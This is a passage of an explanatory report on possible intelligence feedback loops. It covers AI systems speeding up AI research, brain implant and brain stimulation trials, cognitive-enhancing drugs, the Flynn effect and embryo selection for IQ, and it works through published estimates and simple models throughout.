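The first is the return on research, meaning the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Efficiency, staff numbers and experimental compute had each been roughly tripling every year, so the estimated return is 1. The second, r, is how much one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to research effort. The third is how strongly the index responds to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues put this at 6.5, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index and a doubling adds about 4.5.

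Self-sustaining acceleration requires

1 × r × 6.5 > 1,

so r must be above about 0.15, which is where the threshold of 15% per point comes from. At exactly this value, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points, which raises research effort by 1%, which in turn produces another 1% gain in efficiency.

To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the earlier model appeared, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.56, well below 1.

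Even this is probably too high for the period. Staff may have exaggerated, and making people more productive increases only the human part of research effort, since the rest is compute.

A loop of this strength can still speed up progress a great deal. If the product is 0.56, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to further gains of 0.56%, 0.32%, 0.18% and so on, for a total approaching 2.3%. The same applies to growth rates, so if staff and compute keep growing at a constant rate, algorithmic efficiency would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop, and then stop accelerating. A loop too weak to sustain acceleration could therefore still double the pace of progress, as METR estimated.

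Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless think the loop is getting stronger. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and cite Claude's rising score on choosing the next research step and OpenAI's growing use of AI coders. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19% per point, above the threshold.

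The first of the three numbers is almost as uncertain as the second. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return on research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the 9% estimate would exceed it. But research effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold because companies now run so many AI coders, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. In a METR note (2026), two members of the team call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

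### Whether compute holds back AI researchers

One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more now that they have AI. Experiments also need chips, and Epoch AI has estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

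If AI researchers can make up for scarce compute, for example by planning better experiments, the loop can keep strengthening as their numbers grow. Otherwise, they will all be waiting for the same chips. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to settle this with data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, examining how the companies shifted between researchers and compute as their relative price changed.

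How easily labour could replace compute depended on how experiments were counted. Labour could easily replace compute when the measure was total research compute, but hardly at all when useful experiments were assumed to have to grow along with the largest models. Ten years of data from four companies is not enough to decide between the two.

The second assumption would make compute scarcer every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, while the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, the number of full-size experiments the world's chips could run would fall by a sixth to a third each year.

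*On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives reason to think that a model's size affects how much it gains from better algorithms. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tested important innovations on small models and, with help from the published literature, could explain less than a hundredfold improvement. Most of the remainder came from improvements that grow with the size of the model, especially the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. With these included, the team could explain a gain of almost 7,000-fold.

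In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this pattern:

C = min(A, T) × T.

Suppose capability is C = min(A, T)², where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Making the algorithms ten times better changes nothing, because T is still 100. If compute also rises tenfold, capability rises to 1,000,000. If capability worked this way, AI researchers could produce many better algorithms that would not raise capability until somebody built more data centres.

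But past discoveries may reflect what companies wanted. While compute was growing quickly, researchers had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they might look for different ones.

Companies can also use revenue from better models to buy more compute. Cunningham and colleagues think this economic loop is already active at individual companies. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The combined growth rate can rise even if no single company's growth speeds up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate rose towards Anthropic's as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

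### Code that waits for people

Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review is already the bottleneck inside the company, and that Anthropic regards this as a case of Amdahl's law. Automated review can help, but when Anthropic went back over past failures of its claude.ai service, it found that a Claude reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs that caused them before release.

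*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality did not collapse. But developers told to double a count may split their work into smaller pieces, and a firm rarely reverses code that works but is hard for others to build on.

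Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Suppose coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed. Under Amdahl's law, releases would rise by 30% if coding had taken up about 36% of the work behind a release. They would then rise by only about 56% even if coding took no time.

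Unlike most of these firms, an AI company uses what it develops. A new training method is useful to Anthropic as soon as it works there, without anyone having to download it. The gap between activity and results may therefore be smaller in AI research than in ordinary software, but it is still a reason not to assume that Anthropic's 45-fold increase in code produced a similar increase in useful inventions.

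### Gains that may not spread

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The software loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could therefore get better at research faster and faster while remaining mediocre at jobs where success is hard to define or good training data are scarce.

The evidence so far fits such a gap. METR found its doubling on well-specified tasks, while in a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Part of the gap could be due to the time firms take to adopt new tools.

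Narrowness could also weaken the feedback loop, because agents might become excellent at speeding up existing training programs but never find a breakthrough like the transformer. Anthropic replies that such breakthroughs come years apart and that most progress in between is incremental, as researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. A narrow system might also discover something with broad effects, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

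### Slowing the loop on purpose

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If a new model arrived every three months, this experiment would make each cycle about 15% longer. The slowdown would be smaller in practice because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

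Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One likely reason is that researchers keep improving their methods during the six weeks, so a run started in January can produce a better model than one started in November.

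## Clinical trials of brain implants and brain stimulation

In the feedback loop behind Vinge's interface route, an engineer with a brain implant might exchange information with computers faster than hands or voice allow, and use the extra speed to design a better implant for the next engineer. This would work only if the implant outperformed an unimpaired person's ordinary ways of communicating, and if slow communication were holding back the engineering work. Implants have improved a great deal since 2017, but as of December 2026 none has let anyone, healthy or paralysed, outperform an unimpaired person at intellectual work.

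### From electrodes to words

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. In most of the best-performing trials, surgeons push small grids of needle-like electrodes into the motor cortex, which controls movement. Each electrode picks up spikes from nearby neurons. A paralysed person who tries to move still produces these spikes, because the damage is usually further along the path to the muscles.

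A program called a decoder turns the spikes into actions. Suppose a neuron fires 30 times a second when the user tries to move her hand right and 10 times a second when she tries to move it left. A rate of 25 then suggests she is trying to move it right. A single neuron is unreliable, so the decoder combines signals from dozens or hundreds of electrodes.

To train a decoder, researchers need to know what the user was trying to do. They may ask the user to imagine following a cursor that moves by itself, or to try to say a sentence shown on a screen, and then adjust the decoder until its output matches the cursor's movement or the sentence. In the speech system that Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) describe in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound the user is attempting, and a language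 model then finds the most likely words in a vocabulary of 125,000. The signals drift over time, so the decoder keeps recalibrating itself.

### Trials from 2017 to 2026

*High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues, 2017) describes three people who typed by moving a cursor over an on-screen keyboard. The fastest, a man with a spinal cord injury, averaged 39 correct characters a minute, or about 8 words. The other two, who had the degenerative disease ALS, managed 32 and 14.

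The man also reached 3.7 bits per second in a test with random targets. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each correct choice among the test's 36 targets counted as log₂(35), or about 5.1 bits, and each mistake cancelled one correct choice. English letters carry much less information because readers can guess many of them from the ones before. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the figure at about 1 bit per character. By that measure, the man's typing carried only 0.65 bits per second. Figures in bits per second therefore mean little without a description of the test.

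In 2021 the same man tried a different method, imagining that he was writing each letter with a pen, and reached 90 characters a minute. According to the review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, the imagined handwriting was easier to decode than cursor movements.

In 2023 two teams moved on to decoding attempted speech. A Stanford team worked with a woman with ALS, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco, worked with a woman who had had a stroke, using electrodes on the surface of her brain. The review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives their speeds as 62 and 78 words a minute. Both systems got about a quarter of the words wrong. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, working with a man with ALS, cut the error rate to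 2.5% at about 32 words a minute.

The table converts the results at five characters per word and 1 bit per character. The last column ignores errors, so it overstates the performance of the 2023 systems.

| Method | Errors | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor typing, 2017 (best of three users) | Already subtracted | 8 | 0.65 |
| Imagined handwriting, 2021 | 6% of characters, under 1% with autocorrect | 18 | 1.5 |
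| Attempted speech, Stanford, 2023 | 24% of words | 62 | 5.2 |
| Attempted speech, San Francisco, 2023 (1,024-word vocabulary) | 25% of words | 78 | 6.5 |
| Attempted speech, Davis, 2024 | 2.5% of words | 32 | 2.7 |
| Attempted speech at home, 2026 | 8% of sentences rated incorrect | 56 | 4.7 |
| *Typing on a phone* | | 36 | 3.0 |
| *Average typing on a keyboard* | | 51 | 4.3 |
| *Expert typing* | | 120 | 10 |
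| *Speaking* | | 160 | 13 |

The man in the 2024 trial went on to use the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. In 2026, Card and colleagues reported that he had communicated almost two million words and kept a full-time job. When he copied sentences from a screen in the final tests, the system got more than 99% of the words right. At home, he rated 53% of sentences as entirely correct, corrected another 13%, and called 26% mostly correct.

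His average speed is slightly above the 51 words a minute that 168,000 volunteers averaged at a keyboard (The New York Times, 2024). But an unimpaired person can dictate almost three times as fast, without surgery or 20 minutes of daily setup. He also used the implant to move a cursor at 2.9 bits per second, below the best result from 2017, though its electrodes were in an area that mainly controls speech.

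Most of the table's rows describe one person each, and Pandarinath and colleagues designed their tests to find peak rather than typical performance. The results are therefore much better evidence of what an implant can do for a well-supported volunteer than of what an average user could expect.

### What the companies have implanted

The best-known company is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. Its implant has about 1,000 electrodes on flexible threads, which a robot sews into the brain. In *The Merge*, Vance profiles the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who uses the implant to control a cursor. Neuralink reported in 2024 that Arbaugh had selected targets on a grid at 8 bits per second, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people had taken part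 in Neuralink's studies by November 2026.

Synchron avoids opening the skull by passing a mesh tube with 16 electrodes through a vein in the neck to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. This is safer but gives a weaker signal. Its first two users typed 14 and 20 correct characters a minute. They needed an eye tracker to move the cursor and used the implant to click.

Paradromics got permission in November 2025 for its first long-term trial, which aims to restore speech. In an earlier experiment, its implant transmitted more than 200 bits per second about musical tones that a sheep was hearing. That figure measures how much the device can record, not the speed of communication.

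Chinese groups have worked on decoding handwritten Chinese, which is harder than decoding an alphabet. *An EEG dataset for handwriting imagery decoding of Chinese character strokes* describes an implant that recognised 3,500 common characters from attempted handwriting with 86% accuracy and stayed stable for five months. At Zhejiang University, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the path of one paralysed person's imagined pen in *Decoding Handwriting Trajectories from Intracortical Brain Signals for Brain‐to‐Text Communication*. A Tsinghua University team places electrodes on the membrane around the brain instead of in the brain, and has used them to let paralysed people grasp objects with a powered glove.

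### Better decoders from AI research

Some recent progress needed no new hardware. The man in the Davis trial had the same four electrode grids throughout, while the error rate in copying tests fell from 2.5% in the 2024 report to 0.8% in the final tests. Card and colleagues had replaced an older kind of neural network with a transformer, which also needed little or no daily calibration.

Users also contributed to the gains. The man's speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute after he stopped trying to make sounds and only moved his face. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes another user, who typed by attempting finger movements. Practice raised his speed from 30–40 to 110 characters a minute, while the decoder design stayed the same.

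Better AI clearly helps to build better implants, but this gain comes from the computing loop, and nobody has shown that implants help to build better AI. In the growth model for two linked technologies, acceleration depends on the product of the spillovers in both directions. If the spillover from implants to AI is close to zero, the product is too, however much AI improves implants.

Implants have one small feedback loop. Each user's recordings help train the decoder, and a better decoder encourages more use. The gains will soon shrink, because a decoder that already gets 99% of words right can become more reliable but has very few errors left to remove.

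### Musk's "bandwidth problem" and the 10-bit limit

Musk wants Neuralink to do more than restore lost abilities. In remarks that Zheng and Meister quote, he says its long-term purpose is to let people be "symbiotic with AI". He adds that "we have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow. On this view, people think much faster than they can type or speak, and an implant would let them communicate the rest of their thoughts.

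Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded Merge Labs with a similar aim. The company launched in January 2026 with about $250 million in funding, some of it from OpenAI. It hopes to use molecules and ultrasound to reach far more neurons than electrodes can, and to expand what people can imagine and create alongside AI. OpenAI argues that brain interfaces will give people a more natural way to work with AI systems.

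Zheng and Meister argue that no such surplus exists. They estimate how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time and convert that number into bits. An expert typist's 120 words a minute comes to 10 bits per second. Slow fingers can't explain the low rate, because speaking at 160 words a minute only raises it to about 13 bits per second.

Some tasks separate thinking from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, cover their eyes and solve it from memory. One record holder spent about 5.5 seconds studying the cube. There are about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. Competitors tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, whereas studying would take much less time if their hands were the bottleneck. The best memorisers take in about 5 bits per second from binary digits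 and 18 from playing cards.

The senses collect about a billion bits per second, and the brain discards nearly all of them. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone might serve him as well as an implant.

### Replies to Zheng and Meister

The exact rate at which people process information is uncertain. Zheng and Meister's own survey includes 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (Kamper, 2026) measured 25 to 28 bits per second in English audiobooks with its better models. The audiobook readers speak at about 163 words a minute, for which Zheng and Meister's method would give only 14 bits per second. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016)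 found a limit of 3 to 4 bits per second for selecting and prioritising information. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) found that the rate rises with the difficulty of a task, which is evidence against a single fixed limit.

These disagreements allow for a two- to fourfold improvement on 10 bits per second, but they offer little support for the idea that thought runs hundreds of times faster than speech.

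Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit leaves out unconscious control of movement. They think such control carries most of a person's information, according to Xie and Alanwar's *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). This could matter a lot for a robotic arm, which must make many small corrections. It matters less for engineering, which consists largely of deliberate decisions. Sauerbrei has called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025).

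Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, which sells brain implants, defends devices that record a great deal of data. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he argues that an implant may need thousands of electrodes to read a 10-bit decision reliably, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, even though the number takes only a few bits. He also thinks disabled people want to see and move for themselves, which takes far more data than giving a robot orders. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but Angle accepts that extra sensory input is unlikely to speed up thought.

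Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they cannot rule out that the brain forms plans faster than the body expresses them. A decoder might also save time by predicting a word before the user has finished attempting it. However, the brain prepares many words and actions that a person never chooses to express, and somebody has to decide which ones to send. Jiang expects real gains at first, then sharply diminishing returns as that choice becomes the bottleneck.

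Even a much faster link between brain and computer might do little for research. Suppose an engineer spends a fifth of her working time typing, clicking and dictating. By Amdahl's law, an implant that doubled the speed of those activities would make her 1.11 times as fast overall. An infinitely fast one would make her 1.25 times as fast, so all later generations of implant could add only another 12.5%. AI agents may reduce the gain further, because they can turn a short instruction into thousands of lines of code, and she would spend more of her time reading and judging the results. Xie and Alanwar report that comprehension suffers when people read faster than about 45 bits per second.

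Bits per second also do not measure the quality of a decision. In a chess position with 32 legal moves, a beginner and a grandmaster both send 5 bits when they choose one. A device that improved an engineer's memory or reasoning could therefore help her without making communication faster.

### Memory prostheses and brain stimulation

A memory prosthesis is meant to strengthen the brain's own signals while a person is learning. Robert Hampson and colleagues tested one in 2018 on eight people with epilepsy, whose doctors had already placed electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories. The researchers recorded activity there while patients memorised pictures, built a model of the patterns that led to correct answers, and then stimulated the hippocampus with those patterns. Performance improved by about 35% to 37% over each patient's baseline.

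A larger follow-up in 2024 gave more mixed results. Brent Roeder and colleagues tried a related method on 14 patients, stimulating the brain with patterns linked to particular categories of picture. Memory changed significantly in about 22% of the combinations of patient and category, with improvements outnumbering declines by almost two to one.

Closed-loop systems stimulate the brain only after detecting a signal from it. Youssef Ezzyat, Michael Kahana and colleagues (2018) trained a program to detect when a patient was about to fail to learn a word, and stimulated the temporal lobe only at those moments. Recall improved by about 15% in 25 patients with epilepsy. In 2023 the group reported a 19% improvement in eight people with traumatic brain injuries.

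Stimulation at the wrong place or time can do harm. In 2012 Nanthia Suthana and colleagues reported that stimulating the entorhinal area, the main gateway to the hippocampus, improved spatial memory in six patients. Joshua Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated that area and the hippocampus in 49 patients and found that memory got worse. The second study was much larger, but its methods differed.

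All of these participants had a brain disorder. Closed-loop stimulation seems to work mainly by improving learning at moments when it would otherwise be poor, so it may be less useful to an engineer whose memory already works well. The tests also used word lists and sets of pictures, and nobody has shown that a 15% gain on such a test makes anyone better at research.

Stimulation through the skull is easier to try on healthy people. The simplest kind sends a weak constant current between electrodes on the scalp. In a 2015 review, Jared Horvath and colleagues found no reliable effect of a single session on any of the cognitive abilities they examined. Alternating current, which researchers can match to the brain's own rhythms, looks more promising. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2023) combined 102 studies with 2,893 participants and found modest to moderate improvements. Published studies tend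 to overstate such effects because researchers often don't publish negative results.

Results from magnetic stimulation have also been difficult to replicate. In 2014 Jane Wang and colleagues reported that five daily sessions helped 16 healthy adults remember which words went with which faces. In 2020 Joshua Hendrikse and colleagues gave several days of magnetic stimulation and found changes in brain connections but no improvement in this kind of memory.

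### How long one generation takes

Neuralink's history gives a rough idea of the cycle time. The company started in 2016, received permission for human tests from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in May 2023, and implanted its first device in January 2024. In November 2026 the FDA allowed it to begin LINK, a pivotal trial, the large final test before a company applies to sell a device. *Neuralink ALS Trial Opens to Test Brain Implant Control* (John-Anyaehie, 2026) reports that enrolment is open.

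The LINK trial will follow participants for 24 months, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). If the last participant had surgery in early 2027, follow-up would end in early 2029, and the FDA would still have to review the results. One generation of the implant, a treatment for paralysed people, would then have taken about 13 years. The BrainGate programme, which ran most of the university trials described above, implanted its first device in 2004 and is still experimental.

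Smaller improvements arrive much sooner. Many of the threads in Arbaugh's brain slipped out of place within weeks, and about six months after his operation, surgeons placed the second participant's threads deeper. Engineers can change a decoder in a day. But regulators also control how people use a device, and their rules can limit the use of a system that already works. At first, the man in the Davis trial could use his implant only with a researcher present, and he averaged 3.7 hours on the days he used it. Once the trial's rules let his carers set it up, the average rose to 9.5 hours.

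Hardware in the brain is also hard to replace. An engineer who wanted a newer implant would need another operation, with new risks of bleeding and infection. Implant makers can also go out of business, and Zheng and Meister describe blind patients who still have devices in their eyes that were abandoned when this happened.

A healthy engineer has less to gain from surgery than a paralysed patient and faces the same dangers, so regulators have much less reason to allow it. In 2014 the neurologist Philip Kennedy, who had invented an early brain electrode, paid a surgeon in Belize to implant electrodes in his own healthy brain. He temporarily lost the ability to speak, and surgeons later removed part of the implant because the wound would not close. This is perhaps the closest anyone has come to closing the feedback loop, but although the implant let Kennedy record his own speech signals for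 his research, it did not help him think or communicate faster.

Devices that need no surgery could shorten the cycle considerably. *'The pieces are finally in place'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the start-up Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October 2026 to read brain activity with ultrasound, using chips licensed from an existing maker of medical scanners. Kurzweil has joined Subsense, which plans to send nanoparticles into the brain through the nose, according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026).

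Another start-up, Aleph, has released a detailed ultrasound image of the blood vessels in a living human brain, taken through the skull. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) argues that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, whereas ultrasound could record a million separate points. But the method detects changes in blood flow, which lag behind neural activity by a second or more. It might reveal what a person is looking at or thinking about, but the delay would make it hard to use for typing or moving a cursor.

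## Genetic studies and drug trials on raising human cognitive ability

In Vinge's biological route, people with higher cognitive ability would do better biology, and their discoveries would further raise the ability of the next researchers. Implants and electrical stimulation have not achieved this, which leaves drugs, better living conditions and genetic methods. The loop works only if people with higher ability invent more, if some method raises ability enough to matter, and if the people who benefit start doing research soon enough.

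Most studies measure ability by IQ, a combined score on tests of reasoning, memory and vocabulary. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

### Ability and invention

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth began in the United States in 1971 and has followed more than 5,000 talented people. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, researchers found four of the study's five groups by giving seventh-graders the SAT, an exam meant for high-school students. Ordinary tests for that age are too easy to tell the best pupils apart.

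David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell (2014) traced 1,650 participants who had scored in the top 1% in mathematics as children. By about age 50, the group had obtained 681 patents and published 7,572 refereed articles. *Sustained Attention in Intellectually Gifted Children Assessed Using a Continuous Performance Test* cites a follow-up in which the highest scorers in the talent searches, roughly one child in 10,000, earned PhDs at about 50 times the general rate.

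These records cannot show that ability caused the patents, because twelve-year-olds who sit a university entrance exam often have ambitious parents and good schools, and many participants later took accelerated courses. But even within the top 1%, higher scorers later published and patented more than lower scorers, which counts against the idea that ability stops mattering above some threshold.

Finland provides a better test because nearly all young men there take cognitive tests when they start military service. The economists Philippe Aghion, Ufuk Akcigit, Ari Hyytinen and Otto Toivanen matched those scores to patents and family records. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, even when the economists compared brothers close in age. Brothers have the same parents and usually the same home, so family wealth cannot explain the difference. A high score also mattered more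 for becoming an inventor than for becoming a doctor or lawyer.

The comparison of brothers is the strongest evidence for this part of the loop, though the brother with the higher score may also have been healthier or keener on school. The differences in scores also arose naturally, and a treatment that raised scores by the same amount might not bring the curiosity or persistence that often goes with a high score.

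Parents' education, as well as ability, affects who becomes an inventor. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, in *2022 Klein Lecture Parental Education and Invention*, studied 1.45 million Finns and found that children of richer parents invent more, largely because their parents are better educated. To test for cause, they used the distance from the parents' home to the nearest university, which affects whether people take a master's degree. A parent's degree greatly increased a child's chance of becoming an inventor. A country could therefore get more inventors through education, without genetic or drug enhancement.

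### Drugs that increase effort

Drugs have by far the shortest cycle time of the biological methods, because they take effect within hours. Healthy people who want to think better mostly use modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, and methylphenidate (Ritalin), a treatment for attention deficit disorder.

Drug trials have found small and inconsistent benefits. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a combined analysis of methylphenidate trials that found some effect on memory but no significant improvement in attention or in executive function, which includes planning and self-control. *The impact of neuroscience on society*, a review of research on stimulants, reports that the clearest effect is on remembering material after a delay. In *Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking*, Müller, Rowe and colleagues (2013) gave 32 healthy volunteers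 modafinil and another 32 a placebo. The modafinil group did better on the hardest levels of some memory and planning tests and enjoyed the work more, but their creativity did not clearly improve.

Because research rarely resembles a memory test, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) used the knapsack problem in *Not so smart?*. In this task, people choose items of different weights and values to get the most value into a bag with a weight limit. The number of possible combinations grows so quickly with the number of items that a good solution requires a systematic method. In four sessions at least a week apart, forty volunteers took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo in random order, and neither they nor the staff knew which.

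The volunteers put in more effort on the drugs, but their results did not improve. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest with the placebo. They also moved more items in and out of the bag on methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine. On all three drugs, each move added less value. The chance of finding the best solution stayed at about half, and the average value of the final choice fell slightly. Their first attempts at filling the bag were also more random.

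People who were above average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while weaker performers improved. This would weaken the feedback loop, which depends on people who are already good at solving hard problems. However, Bowman and colleagues tested single doses on a small group, so the results may not apply to people who have adjusted to a drug over months.

A trial with chess players was more encouraging. Andreas Franke and colleagues (2017) had 39 players take modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo and play more than 3,000 short games against a computer. Players on modafinil or methylphenidate thought longer and lost more games by running out of time. When the researchers excluded those games, both drugs improved the players' results. Experienced players may have had better methods to apply the extra effort to.

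None of this has led to successive generations of stronger drugs. Doctors have prescribed amphetamines since the 1930s and methylphenidate since the 1950s. If these drugs helped chemists find much better ones, the evidence should be visible by now.

### The Flynn effect

In the 1980s, the political scientist James Flynn showed that people in many countries were scoring higher on IQ tests than earlier generations had on the same tests. This is the largest measured rise in scores, and it came from neither drugs nor genetics. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found an average rise of about 2.8 IQ points per decade between 1909 and 2013. Test makers reset the average to 100 in each new edition, which hides the rise.

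Better nutrition, less childhood disease, smaller families and longer schooling probably all helped raise IQ scores. The evidence for schooling is especially good because some countries changed the school-leaving age. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of such changes with other research and found that an extra year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points. Severe iodine deficiency in early life lowers a child's IQ by around 12 points, and iodised salt prevents it for a few cents per person a year.

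People probably did not become more intelligent in every sense. The average person of 1910 would score about 70 on today's IQ scale, close to the usual cut-off for intellectual disability, yet people then managed farms and businesses well. The gains were about twice as large on abstract puzzles as on tests of vocabulary and knowledge. Much of the rise may therefore reflect practice in the kind of thinking that schools reward.

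The rise in IQ scores has also reversed in some countries. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that Norwegian conscripts' scores peaked among men born in the mid-1970s and then declined. The same rise and fall appeared between older and younger brothers, so the cause must be environmental rather than a change in which families had more children.

The Flynn effect was part of a feedback loop. Research made countries richer, richer countries paid for better food and longer schooling, and the pupils who benefited grew up to do more research. But Bloom and colleagues found that US research productivity fell by about 5% a year during much of this period. Either higher test scores added little to people's ability to do research, or research became harder faster than people became better at it. The gains from better food and schooling are also limited, since a child who already gets enough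 iodine gains nothing from more.

### How much choosing an embryo could add

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and doctors can test the DNA of a few cells from each. A polygenic score predicts a trait from that DNA by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. To build one for IQ, researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people who have taken cognitive tests, find which variants are more common among high scorers, and give each a small weight.

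R² is the share of the differences in a trait, measured as variance, that a score predicts. Scores often predict differences between strangers better than differences between siblings, and only accuracy between siblings helps parents choose an embryo. R² therefore means here the share of the population's variance in IQ that a score would predict if it worked only as well between strangers as it does between siblings. The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score follows in three steps:

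1. The variance of IQ is 15², or 225. If R² is 10%, the score predicts 22.5 of this.
2. About half of the predicted variance lies between couples, where it is of no use to parents. The other half, 11.25, lies between embryos of the same couple. Its square root gives a standard deviation of about 3.35 points.
3. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying 1.54 by 3.35 gives a gain of about 5 points.

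The general formula is

gain = i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2),

where i(n) is the expected best of n draws in standard deviations. The table gives the gain in IQ points over an embryo chosen at random.

| Embryos | R² = 5% | R² = 10% | R² = 20% | R² = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

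Increasing either the number of embryos or R² has strong diminishing returns. Roughly doubling the gain takes a hundred times as many embryos or four times the R². Better biology could raise R² only up to the heritability of IQ, the share of its variance that comes from genetic differences.

### Why published estimates differ

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post on their paper, reports their estimate that selecting the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points. They assumed that a future genetic score could predict differences among embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which corresponds to an R² of 50%.

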